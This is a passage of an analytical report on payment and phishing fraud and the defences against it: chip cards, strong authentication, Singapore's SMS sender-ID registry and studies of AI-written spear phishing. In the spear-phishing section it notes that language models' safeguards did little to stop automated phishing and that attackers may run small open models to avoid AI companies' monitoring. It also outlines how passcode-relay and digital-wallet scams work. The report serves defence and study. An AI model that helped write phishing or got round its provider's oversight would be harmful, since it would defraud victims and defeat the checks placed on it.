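The United States adopted chips a decade later, and no law required them. In October 2015, the card networks shifted liability for counterfeit fraud on chip cards from the issuing bank to any merchant without a chip terminal. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* compares fraud before and after the change.

| Measure | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
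| Fraud on in-person card payments | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Fraud on remote card payments | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.45 | $18.71 |

Here, unlike in Britain, remote fraud rose faster than remote spending, which grew by about 11 per cent. Had the fraud rate stayed at its 2015 level, remote fraud would have reached about $3.8 billion. The actual total was about $0.8 billion higher, almost exactly the amount by which in-person fraud fell. This match could mean that fraud moved from in-person to remote payments, but it does not prove it.

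Two details in the Federal Reserve's data suggest that this reading is too simple. First, the fraud rate on remote payments was already rising by about $1.10 per $10,000 each year between 2012 and 2015, so perhaps a third of the 2016 increase would have happened anyway. This comparison is rough because the earlier figures come from a survey of banks and the later ones from a survey of card networks. Second, although only about a quarter of in-person spending in 2016 used the chip, the fraud rate on the remaining in-person payments fell by 19 per cent. This could be diffusion of benefits, if counterfeiters overestimated how many shops had the new terminals. It could also mean that the shops with the most fraud installed them first.

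The card networks denied that chip cards had caused a surge in online fraud. At an industry conference covered in American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong*, a Visa executive said that remote fraud was growing in dollars but not as a percentage of sales, and a Mastercard executive said the company had seen few spikes. Mark Horwedel, who ran a merchants' association, replied that remote fraud was rising partly because online sales were growing and partly because it was easy to commit.

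Both sides had money at stake, as the networks had promoted the chip and merchants generally pay for remote fraud. The Federal Reserve's figures, from 2018, support Horwedel's position. Its figures for 2016 contradict Visa's statement, whether remote fraud is measured as a share of remote spending or of all card spending, though Visa may have been describing only its own cards.

Data from merchants is less clear. Hayashi and her colleagues examined chargebacks, in which a bank takes a disputed payment back from a merchant. Chargebacks for remote fraud rose for some kinds of merchant but fell overall. They suspected that their sample had too few remote payments, since other estimates showed remote fraud rising. Fraud chargebacks also rose at petrol stations, which had until 2020 to install chip terminals. Hayashi and her colleagues read this as a sign that offenders were exploiting magnetic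 stripes more while they still could. London's car thieves had similarly turned to older cars without steering locks.

The longer-term results of chip cards in the United States are disappointing. Hayashi calculates that the counterfeit fraud rate on debit card networks that traditionally ask for a PIN fell from $3.20 per $10,000 in 2015 to $1.70 in 2021. On Visa, Mastercard and similar networks, which traditionally relied on a signature, the rate was $9.00 in 2015 and $9.10 in 2021. Australia and France had rates of about 10 cents.

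One likely reason is that offenders make counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips. When the terminal cannot read the chip, the shop falls back on the magnetic stripe. A bank that keeps the stripe as a backup for honest customers also lets offenders use it.

### Strong customer authentication

Chips protect payments at a terminal. For remote payments, European law now requires strong customer authentication, which means the payer must prove their identity with two independent factors. The factors must come from different categories: something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint).

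1. The shopper enters card details, and the shop sends the payment request to the shopper's bank.
2. The bank checks whether the payment qualifies for an exemption.
3. If it does not, the bank asks for two factors. For example, the shopper unlocks the bank's app with a fingerprint on a phone that the bank has already registered.
4. The shopper sees the amount and the payee and approves them. The bank's system generates a code that is valid only for that amount and that payee, a requirement called dynamic linking.
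5. The bank releases the money.

An offender therefore needs more than stolen card details or a stolen password. Dynamic linking also stops an offender who intercepts an approved payment and changes the recipient, because the authentication code no longer matches.

Early evidence from France suggests that strong authentication reduces remote payment fraud. By 2017, according to King, 73 per cent of French merchants supported 3-D Secure, a protocol for authenticating online card payments. It covered 41 per cent of remote payments, and the remote fraud rate had fallen sharply for two years. Chip cards cannot account for this decline, because they had already been standard in France for decades.

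The European rule has many exceptions to keep payments convenient. Banks may skip the second factor for contactless and other small payments, regular payments, payees the customer has marked as trusted, and remote payments of up to €500 that the bank itself assesses as low-risk. The rule does not cover telephone orders or payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, such as subscriptions. In 2024, banks applied strong authentication to about 64 per cent of electronic card payments by value but only 40 per cent by number.

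### Fraud with and without the second factor

The most complete data come from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, which the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) compiled from banks' reports. It covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, an increase of 17 per cent calculated from unrounded figures. The total value of payments also grew, so fraud stayed at about 0.002 per cent of that value.

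Fraudulent credit transfers, which move money directly from one bank account to another, came to €2.5 billion in 2024, up 24 per cent. Card fraud came to €1.3 billion, up 4 per cent. The EBA (2025) press release gives €2.2 billion for credit transfers, but that figure measures the losses that banks, customers and others recorded, which can differ from the value of the fraudulent payments in timing and amount.

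Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of payments with it. When the recipient's payment provider was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, the rate for payments without it was three times higher by value and four times higher by number. The overall card fraud rate was about 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the EEA than for domestic payments.

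Authentication alone cannot explain the 17-fold gap. Cross-border card payments as a whole, including those within the EEA, where the rule applies, had more than seven times the fraud rate of domestic ones. Card payments to recipients outside the EEA were also much riskier even when the bank applied strong authentication. The EBA and ECB suggest that poor cooperation between payment companies in different countries contributes to the gap.

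The twofold gap inside the EEA is also hard to interpret, because banks choose which payments to exempt. Among credit transfers, fraud is actually higher for authenticated payments than for others. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the kinds of transfer that banks exempt, such as those between a customer's own accounts, which offenders seldom target. That explanation is reasonable, but the same kind of selection can also distort the comparison for cards. The data begin in 2022, after the rule took effect, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison.

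The EBA and ECB also suggest that offenders target exempt payments, because most types of exempt remote card payments had fraud rates above the 0.033 per cent average for all card payments. That average includes payments in shops, which are much safer, so the 0.091 per cent rate for all remote card payments is a fairer benchmark. Payments that banks had exempted as low-risk had a fraud rate close to this. That suggests the banks' risk analysis was poor at identifying safer payments, but it does not show that offenders sought out the exempt ones.

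Offenders manipulated the payer into making the transfer in 65 per cent of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74 per cent in 2024. By number, the share rose from 55 to 71 per cent. Multiplying the value shares by the total value of credit-transfer fraud in each year gives an increase of about €540 million in fraud by manipulation. All other credit-transfer fraud fell slightly, so manipulation accounts for the whole rise in transfer fraud and about nine-tenths of the rise in all payment fraud.

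Strong authentication cannot stop fraud in which the real customer approves the payment on their own phone. Customers bore about 85 per cent of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024 and 38 per cent of those from card fraud. The EBA and ECB suggest that some banks may treat any authenticated payment as one the customer authorised. A bank that can pass the loss on to customers has less reason to spend money preventing it.

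### Stealing the passcode

Many banks text a one-time passcode to the customer's registered phone to check that the payer has it. UK Finance reports that criminals trick customers into disclosing these codes, then use them to make a single online purchase or to register the card in a digital wallet.

In the wallet version, the offender obtains the card details, perhaps from a fake delivery page, and enters them into the wallet on his own phone. The bank then texts the customer a code. The offender poses as the bank's fraud team and asks the customer to read it out, or uses a fake website to collect it. Once he enters the code, his phone works as the customer's card.

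Registering a wallet is not a payment, so the bank has no amount or payee to link the code to. Once the wallet is registered, the offender can authenticate payments by unlocking his own phone and keep spending until someone notices. Any secret that a customer can read aloud has this weakness. Passkeys are one answer because they let customers log in without a code they could disclose.

British data show both the effect of authentication and its limits. Unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, cost £703.4 million in 2025, down 5 per cent, and banks blocked a further £1.68 billion. Fraud through online, telephone and mobile banking fell 27 per cent to £104.4 million. But cases of unauthorised fraud rose 11 per cent to a record 3.81 million, and losses to authorised fraud also rose.

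Most of those cases were remote purchases. Britain kept the European rule after leaving the EU and began enforcing it for online card payments in March 2022. Remote-purchase losses fell from £412.5 million in 2021 to £360.5 million in 2023, continuing a decline that began after 2018. They then rose to £423.5 million in 2025, and the number of cases rose by half between 2023 and 2025.

The average loss per remote purchase case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, and UK Finance credits authentication with part of this drop. The payout R in the profit model therefore fell by more than half. But cases more than doubled over the same period, so offenders took almost the same total. Banks refund nearly all of these victims, but they still have to report the fraud and replace a card.

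### What came before generative AI

Most of this shift has nothing to do with generative AI. Remote-purchase fraud in Britain first passed £300 million in 2008. *Fraud losses on cards drop* (2011), from the British fraud-reporting service Action Fraud, attributes most of the £12.7 million lost to telephone-banking fraud in 2010 to cold calls and fake emails that tricked customers into disclosing their security details. Authorised fraud already came to £236 million in 2017, when British banks first collected figures on it.

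The European data allow a rough test of AI's effect, because they start before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the first half of that year, manipulation of the payer already accounted for 57 per cent of credit-transfer fraud by value. That share rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2022, one in the first half of 2023, and four or five in each half-year after that. The series does not suggest that the trend sped up when good chatbots became widely available. AI may have helped to sustain the trend, but the reporting categories do not record whether an offender used it.

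The rebound in British remote-purchase fraud from 2024 fits the timing of AI better. UK Finance attributes it to the theft of passcodes. In a foreword to its report, the companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that phishing attempts rose 140 per cent in 2025 and that criminals use AI to make impersonation more convincing. Both companies sell fraud detection, and they do not estimate how many of the attempts involved AI.

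AI could nevertheless greatly reduce the labor needed to steal passcodes. A code expires within minutes, so the offender has to be in contact with the customer when it arrives. On the phone, this has required a human caller for each victim.

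## Singapore's register of text-message senders

Scammers can also collect passcodes without speaking to anyone, by sending texts that link to a fake bank website. In December 2021 they sent such texts, under the bank's name, to customers of OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks. Once customers had entered their log-in details and passcodes, the scammers could take over their accounts. By 30 December at least 469 people had lost S$8.5 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Text Messages Targeting OCBC Bank Customers* (2021). OCBC's final count (2022) was 790 victims and S$13.7 million, or about S$17,300 each. About 80 per cent of the money was lost in the eight days from 23 December. OCBC repaid all the victims and admitted that its response had fallen short.

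### How a forged name joined a genuine thread

A company that sends texts in bulk can show a name, called a sender ID, instead of a phone number. In 2021, senders chose this name themselves and nobody had to check it. Phones group texts into threads by sender, so a text from anyone who entered "OCBC" appeared beneath the bank's real messages. OCBC explained at the time that phones could not distinguish between the two. A customer who scrolled up to check whether the sender was genuine would have found real messages from the bank.

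Singapore had begun a pilot register of sender names in August 2021, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2022). It had a serious gap, because people could still receive spoofed texts that used a registered name, as the communications ministry, MCI (2022), told parliament. In March 2022 the government replaced it with the Singapore SMS Sender ID Registry, which works like this:

1. An organisation registers the names it wants to use.
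2. It sends its texts through an aggregator, a company that passes bulk messages to phone operators.
3. If someone else tries to send a text under a registered name, the aggregator blocks it.
4. If nobody has registered the name, the text arrives under the heading "Likely-SCAM".

The first three steps date from 2022, and the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Relevance of ScamShield Mobile App* describes the blocking. Registration was voluntary until 31 January 2023. It then became compulsory for every organisation, including those abroad, that texts Singapore mobile numbers under a name (Baker McKenzie, 2023).

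The label began on the same day. In its *Factsheet on Full SMS Sender ID Registry Regime*, the telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), compares it to a spam folder. Phones group texts by sender name, so texts from unregistered senders now appear together in one thread, separate from the bank's. IMDA meant the label to be temporary and planned to block unregistered names instead, but its later assessment, with figures up to December 2023, still describes labelling.

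### Text scams before and after

IMDA reported that text scams fell 64 per cent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to Mobile World Live, a trade publication. This is weak evidence that the register worked. The starting quarter included the OCBC attack, so some fall was likely anyway. OCBC said on 30 January 2022 that it had seen no further fraud from the attack for several weeks, and the new register did not start until March. Registration was voluntary throughout the period, and only 198 organisations had signed up by October 2022.

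By December 2023, when registration was compulsory, the number was close to 4,000. IMDA credits the register with reducing text scams, but phone operators had been blocking reported scam texts and malicious links since 2019 and began scanning texts for scams in 2022, so any of these measures could explain a fall.

Police later recorded a larger fall in scams that began with a text, from 1,285 in 2024 to 450 in 2025, or 65 per cent. The ministry for digital development, MDDI (2026), takes this as a sign that new measures and tougher enforcement are working. The register was already two years old, so newer measures probably explain more of this drop than the register does. From January 2025, for example, people who gave away their SIM cards for scams faced up to three years in prison.

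The best evidence for the register is that it stops scammers from texting under a registered name. Singapore's government agencies now send their texts under one name, "gov.sg". They have sent 360 million texts under that name, and scammers have sent none, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

### Did the scammers move to other channels?

The police record how scammers first contacted each victim. The table combines figures from the 2026 brief and the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* and *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. The half-year figures cover only the main channels.

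| First contact | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging apps | 15,145 | 9,355 | 4,731 | 4,636 |
| Social media | 14,991 | 10,448 | 5,883 | 4,488 |
| Phone calls | 6,739 | 5,477 | 3,206 | 1,631 |
| Online shopping platforms | 5,079 | 3,804 | 1,857 | 1,890 |
| Text messages | 1,285 | 450 | – | – |
| Email | 792 | 934 | – | – |
| All scams | 51,501 | 37,308 | 19,644 | 16,821 |

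Text scams fell by 835 cases in 2025. Of the ten channels the police list, only email, classified advertisements and streaming services grew, by a combined 240 cases. Even if all of those cases came from scammers who had given up on texts, they would offset only 29 per cent of the fall. However, displacement into the larger channels would barely show in the figures. If all 835 cases had moved to messaging apps, cases there would still have fallen by more than a third.

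The weighted displacement quotient for 2025 is also inconclusive, because it depends on the control. With phone calls as the place scammers might move to and online shopping as the control, it is −0.84, meaning that displacement cancelled 84 per cent of the gain. With scams on other websites as the control, it is +1.45, which points to a large diffusion of benefits. Neither control is sound, because the government was acting against scams on shopping platforms and websites at the same time.

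Texts also carried too few scams to explain Singapore's earlier rise in cases. Total cases more than doubled, from 23,933 in 2021 to 51,501 in 2024, while the government was tightening control of texts. In 2023 they rose by 14,835, almost 19 times the number of victims in the OCBC attack. E-commerce and job scams made up 40 per cent of all cases in 2024, and scams such as selling fake concert tickets do not depend on impersonating a bank.

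Scam cases on messaging apps grew faster than scams overall, from 12,368 in 2023 to 15,145 in 2024. The 2024 figure was about 1,470 higher than if they had grown in line with the total. Cases on Telegram almost doubled. The police also saw more scammers adding people to investment chat groups on Telegram and WhatsApp, which looks more like scammers using a new opportunity than moving away from texts.

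The clearest sign of displacement in these figures is the rise in cases on TikTok. In June 2024 the government imposed anti-scam codes on several services, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but not TikTok. In 2025 cases fell by about 3,500 on Facebook and 1,200 on Instagram, and rose by about 740 on TikTok, so at most about 16 per cent of the reduction moved to TikTok. By 2026 the police counted TikTok among the designated services, and cases there fell 16 per cent in the first half of the year.

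Some phishing has moved from ordinary texts to Apple's iMessage, where scammers pose as couriers. iMessages travel over the internet, so they never pass through the aggregators that check the register, yet on an iPhone they arrive in the same app as texts. This is a clear case of tactical displacement, though the police do not say how many cases it accounts for. The Inquirer reports that the government has ordered Apple and Google to block fake uses of "gov.sg" and other official names on their messaging services. In August 2026 the government also brought both companies' messaging apps under its anti-scam codes.

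PayNow, Singapore's instant payment system, had a similar gap. It let customers choose the nickname that others saw, and scammers chose the names of real people and organisations. Banks had to drop the feature for retail customers in June 2026.

### What happened to losses

The police break losses down by type of scam, not by channel. Figures for a single channel are rare, but The New Paper's *Look out for these scams on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp* puts losses through Meta's platforms at about S$280 million and attributes nearly half of all cases to them. Totals are also erratic because a few large cases can change them sharply, and four cases made up more than half of the S$461 million rise in losses in 2024.

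Phishing losses fell from S$59.4 million in 2024 to S$39.9 million in 2025, and from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026. The method also changed. In 2025, 2,670 phishing cases began with a social media advertisement, and the victims lost S$4.6 million, or about S$1,700 each, a tenth of the average loss in the OCBC attack. If the advertisers were former text scammers, the displacement was benign, because victims lost far less on average.

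Phone scams became fewer in 2025 but almost certainly more costly. "Fake friend" calls, in which a stranger pretends to be someone the victim knows, fell by 2,628 cases, which cut losses by S$8.9 million. Impersonation of government officials, mostly by call, rose by 1,859 cases and added S$91.6 million in losses. This shift would count as malign displacement if the same offenders were responsible, but they may not have been, because police in Singapore and Malaysia broke up three of the fake-friend gangs in 2024. Losses to impersonation of officials fell by 32 per cent in the first half of 2026.

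All these figures depend on victims reporting scams. Singapore has no estimate of how many do not, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Measures to Address Underreporting of Scam Cases* (2025).

### Blocking and authenticating calls

Caller numbers have the same weakness as sender names, since a caller can make almost any number appear on the victim's screen. Operators' two main defences are to block calls that arrive from abroad showing a local number, except those from travelling customers, and to authenticate the number. In the American and Canadian system, STIR/SHAKEN, the operator where a call begins attaches a digital signature showing how sure it is that the caller may use that number, and the receiving operator checks the signature. Older parts of the phone network cannot carry the signature. A valid signature does not show that the caller is honest, so a scammer who rents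 a number legally will pass the check.

Regulators often report how many calls and texts operators have blocked, but these counts are a poor measure of fraud. Malaysia blocked 2.1 billion suspicious calls and unsolicited texts between 2022 and August 2025 (The Star, *2.1 billion scam calls, unsolicited SMS blocked by MCMC since 2022*, 2025), yet it lost RM2.77 billion to financial scams in 2025 (The Star, *RM2.77bil lost to financial scams last year, highest in three years*, 2026). Losses might have been higher without the blocking, and the number of blocked calls rises whenever scammers make more of them.

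Australia's figures are more informative, though they concern texts. Its operators blocked more than 336 million scam texts after new rules took effect in July 2022, and complaints about such texts fell 86 per cent in a year, according to the regulator's figures in Commsrisk's *Australia Blocks 5.3mn Scam SMS Messages Per Week*. Australia was then only planning to pilot a sender register, so a large fall in complaints can accompany filtering without a register. This is another reason not to credit Singapore's fall to its register alone.

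Operators in Singapore blocked more than 260 million suspected scam calls in 2025 and over 70 million in the first half of 2026, a little over half the 2025 rate. Scam cases that began with a call also fell by half. Scammers were probably calling less, because catching a larger share of the same calls would have raised the number blocked. Fake-friend scams account for up to 44 per cent of the fall in cases. More than 1.3 million subscribers have now chosen to block all overseas calls.

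Scammers who cannot call from abroad under a false number can use local SIM cards, which they get through mules and shell companies. The police shut down more than 9,200 scam-related mobile lines in 2023, 57,700 in 2024 and 105,000 in 2025. The rise partly reflects more intensive policing, but it also fits a pattern in India that the Mobile Ecosystem Forum, an industry body, described to the British regulator Ofcom. As scammers there sent fewer texts through business channels, they sent far more from ordinary phone numbers. The Forum expected the same to happen in Britain if Britain controlled only business texts. Since February 2026, Singapore has limited each person to ten postpaid SIM cards.

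Singapore's main banks have also added an app notification that appears when they call a customer. If someone claims to be calling from the bank and no notification appears, the call is suspect. The check does not depend on the number displayed, and a cloned voice does not help a caller pass it.

### Why AI-written text makes little difference

Before chatbots, a badly written scam text might have put off some readers. Scammers can now get fluent messages in any of Singapore's languages. But the aggregator checks the sender's name against a register, so the wording doesn't affect the result.

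In the profit model, the chance of success p is the chance that a text arrives under the bank's name multiplied by the chance that the recipient falls for it. If 0.5 per cent of recipients fall for it and the register stops 98 per cent of texts, p drops from 0.5 to 0.01 per cent. To make up for that through better writing, the scammer would need a text that fools 25 per cent of recipients. These numbers are illustrative, but there is a real limit to what better writing can achieve, because a text can only persuade people who receive it.

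AI-written text threatens the filters that scan a message's content more than it threatens the register. A scammer can have a chatbot reword each text so that no two match, though the link must still lead to a website that the authorities can block. A scammer could also try to register a name through a shell company or break into a registered sender's account, and AI might help with the forged documents or phishing needed.

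The register does not cover email. In the first half of 2026, losses in Singapore to scams that impersonate a company's suppliers or executives, mostly by email, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million.

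## AI-written phishing aimed at employees

The email scams whose losses nearly tripled in Singapore target people at work. Some ask an employee to make a payment, and others try to steal a login to the employer's systems. Spear phishing, or phishing tailored to one recipient, used to require research on each target, so offenders saved it for valuable ones. AI can now do the research and the writing for a few cents. Researchers have tested how much this helps offenders by sending people simulated phishing emails and counting the clicks.

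### How many people click

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for information about each target, wrote a profile and composed an email. The models' safeguards did little to prevent this.

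Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They started with only email addresses and used small open models on their own hardware, as an offender might to avoid an AI company's monitoring. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, taking seven minutes each.

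| Type of email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | – | 3.7% |
| Tailored by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, checked by a person | 56% | – |

The 2024 result drew attention because AI matched human experts, but each group had only about 25 people, so the 54 per cent click rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 72 per cent. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join a research project, so the AI's individually tailored emails did no better than a single email on a well-chosen topic.

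AI personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 among similar people, less than the near tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. Their comparison overstates the effect because everyone who received a tailored email had information about them online, whereas most people who received a generic one did not. The lower estimate instead compares tailored emails with generic ones sent to 600 people who did have information online. Averaged across the three subgroups, about 6.8 per cent of these people clicked on the AI-written generic email and 4.9 per cent on the human-written one.

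More information about the target did not make the AI's emails more effective. Among the people with the most material online, only 6.3 per cent clicked, compared with more than 12 per cent of the others. The researchers found that the models drifted from the facts when they had many to work with. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, found a similar limit when they asked 180 American workers to rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. With each extra layer of detail, the odds that a worker would say they'd open the link rose by 28 per cent, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The workers knew the emails were fake, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would respond in a busy inbox.

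In other respects the university experiment probably understates the threat. The employees had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming. All three studies used models from 2024 or early 2025, which are far behind those available in late 2026. The expert's 24.2 per cent gives a rough idea of what a better model might achieve with the same information.

The difference in cost is much larger than the difference in clicks. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to generate 4,010 emails, or $0.03 per email and roughly $0.30 per click. The human expert needed about 29 minutes of work per click. In the profit model, AI therefore gives an offender most of the benefit of spear phishing at close to the cost of bulk email.

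### From a click to a loss

After an employee clicks a phishing link, the offender usually still needs them to type in a password, and then has to get past any second check and find something worth stealing. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked on 12.47 per cent of the emails, but in the campaigns that asked for login details, only 2.99 per cent submitted them. Very roughly, one click in four led to an employee submitting login details.

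Suppose an offender emails 1,000 employees, and a quarter of those who click give up their passwords. Generic messages with a 4 per cent click rate would yield about ten passwords, and AI-tailored messages with a 10 per cent rate about 25. The two campaigns would have the same result if one password is enough to enter the company's network, or if a password alone is useless. Better writing matters most when the offender needs to deceive a particular person, such as the one who approves payments.

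Click rates also don't measure frauds that need no link. A fraudster posing as a supplier can email the accounts department, ask it to use a new bank account, and succeed if an employee replies and transfers the money. None of these experiments measured whether AI makes such requests more successful.

### Checking the sender

Email was designed without any check on the sender's address, just as text messages in Singapore could once carry any name the sender chose. Companies now use three standards that, according to *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), verify that mail comes unaltered from authorised systems. With SPF, a company publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, its server adds a digital signature that no longer matches if someone alters the message. With DMARC, the company tells receiving systems what to do with mail that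 carries its address but passes neither check.

Better writing does not help an offender get past these checks, just as it does not help with Singapore's register. The checks have the same limit as authenticated phone numbers, because they confirm which domain sent a message but not whether its owner is honest. A message can pass if it comes from a domain that resembles the company's or from a genuine account that an offender has broken into.

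AI can, however, reduce the need for a forged address. The emails in the German experiment came from outside domains that suited their stories, such as a conference or a training provider. A stranger's message about the recipient's research can seem reasonable even if it doesn't appear to come from their employer.

### Filtering the content

Mail filters examine a message's text, links and technical headers, and some check a link again when the recipient clicks it. They are good at recognising messages that other people have already reported. When Heiding and colleagues tried to use genuine spam for their control group, many email programs blocked it until the researchers reworded it. AI weakens this defence by varying the wording, as it does with scam texts.

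The German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in the researchers' attacks. They point out that a filter could still have caught the campaign by its reused sender names. Reused servers and domains can also expose a campaign.

AI can also screen incoming mail for phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious 381 emails were, and it caught 97 per cent of the 363 phishing emails without wrongly flagging any of the 18 legitimate ones. However, their own tool had written most of the phishing emails, and 18 legitimate emails are too few to measure false alarms, since finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 per cent. An employee who receives 50 genuine emails a day would lose one a day to a filter that wrongly blocked just 2 per cent of them.

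### Training staff

Most large employers train staff to spot phishing, often by sending simulated emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. The best test of this training comes from UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly campaigns sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole period. Control group members who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson, which was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had fallen for.

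Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, with about 1.8 per cent of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8 per cent on one about the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

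All employees also had to take an annual security course. Those who had completed it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. This part of the study was not randomised, but it covered many months and many kinds of email.

The effect was small partly because few employees received much training. In a typical campaign only about one in ten clicked, so the rest saw no lesson. More than half of those who clicked left the training page within ten seconds, and only 24 per cent of sessions were completed. People who had finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to fail a later test, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

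Other studies broadly agree. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and found that lessons shown after someone clicked a phishing link could even make people more susceptible. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised an employee's chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that a mistake without consequences emboldens some people. Pages that urged staff to report suspicious mail largely removed the effect.

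Rozema and Davis found no significant benefit from training among 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm. However, their untrained group had only 462 people, so chance alone could move its click rate by two or three percentage points. The study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

Companies that sell training reject these conclusions. In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, which supplied the hospital's annual course, acknowledges his bias but calls such studies limited and says the training in them does not follow his company's recommendations. He says that customers who train and test staff at least monthly cut their click rates from more than 30 per cent to under 5 per cent, and that fewer than 3 per cent of customers have had a data breach while with the company.

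The hospital sent simulated emails about once a month, so the objection about frequency is weak there. KnowBe4's figures cover far more companies but, as Grimes presents them, include no untrained control group. A customer's click rate can fall because later test emails are easier to spot, or because staff learn to recognise the tests. Such effects can be large. In the San Diego results, switching from one email to another could change the click rate seventeenfold.

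Grimes's best argument is that some phishing will always get past technical defences, so employees have to recognise it. The evidence that they can help is stronger for reporting phishing than for not clicking on it. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports let the company detect new campaigns quickly and that people kept reporting over long periods. In the financial technology firm, the first report came before the first click in 36 to 55 per cent of cases. Once an email is reported, security staff can remove it from everyone else's inbox, though this is harder if each recipient got a different one.

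Better-written phishing emails are harder for trainees to spot. Rozema and Davis graded their emails on a scale from the US standards agency NIST, based on how many visible errors a message contains and how well it fits the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7.0 per cent of the easy emails and 15.0 per cent of the hard ones. AI removes errors and improves the fit, so it moves messages towards the hard end of the scale. No trial has yet shown whether training on AI-tailored emails would help.

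### From one-time codes to passkeys

Because some employees will always give away a password, many employers also require a one-time code from a phone. Criminals adapted by relaying the login in real time. A fake page passes whatever the victim types to the genuine site. When the genuine site asks for a code, the fake page asks for it too and passes it on before it expires. The site then accepts the criminal as the user. Criminals can rent such pages instead of building them, and police have tried to shut down some of the rental services.

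A relay works because nothing in a code ties it to the site where the user types it. A passkey is tied to a site:

1. When the user registers, the device creates two linked keys. It gives the site the public key and keeps the private key to itself.
2. At each login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The user unlocks the device, for example with a fingerprint, and it signs the challenge together with the address of the site the browser is visiting.
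4. The site uses the public key to check the signature and confirms that the address is its own.

The device has no passkey for a lookalike site's address. If a criminal relays the genuine site's challenge, a signature made for the fake address does not work on the real one. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) says that binding passkeys to a site's address prevents replay on lookalike domains. A hardware key, such as a small USB device, works the same way.

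However well the email is written, a victim who believes it and clicks has no password or code to hand over. The device proves that it holds a secret without revealing it, as a payment card's chip does.

Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, built two attacks on passkeys. One corrupted the device that creates the keys, and the other changed which websites the victim's browser trusted and intercepted its traffic. Both require control over the victim's equipment or connection, which an email alone does not give. They conclude that the claim that passkeys resist phishing "largely holds true".

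Passkeys have practical weaknesses, though. According to *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026), a user who loses a device also loses its passkey, unless a service such as iCloud has copied it to another device. Older equipment may not support passkeys at all. Employers therefore need another way to let people in. If the backup is a password and a texted code, criminals can ask for those instead, just as card counterfeiters damaged chips so that shops would use the magnetic stripe.

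### Where the attackers went next

Google's security company Mandiant investigates serious break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that email phishing fell from 14 per cent of initial entry methods in 2024 to 6 per cent in 2025. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim by phone, rose to 11 per cent and became the second most common method, behind software flaws at 32 per cent. According to Help Net Security, these shares cover only the investigations in which Mandiant could identify the entry method.

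Kutscher (2026) says in *M-Trends 2026* that email phishing fell because automated defences improved, and that attackers switched to the phone. Some of the fall must be real, because the number of email cases could have stayed the same only if Mandiant's caseload had more than doubled. But shares of one company's cases cannot show that the same attackers changed method. The one-in-3,949 filter result also does not fit well with the claim that better defences reduced email phishing, although a small experiment gives a filter fewer patterns to learn from than a criminal campaign does.

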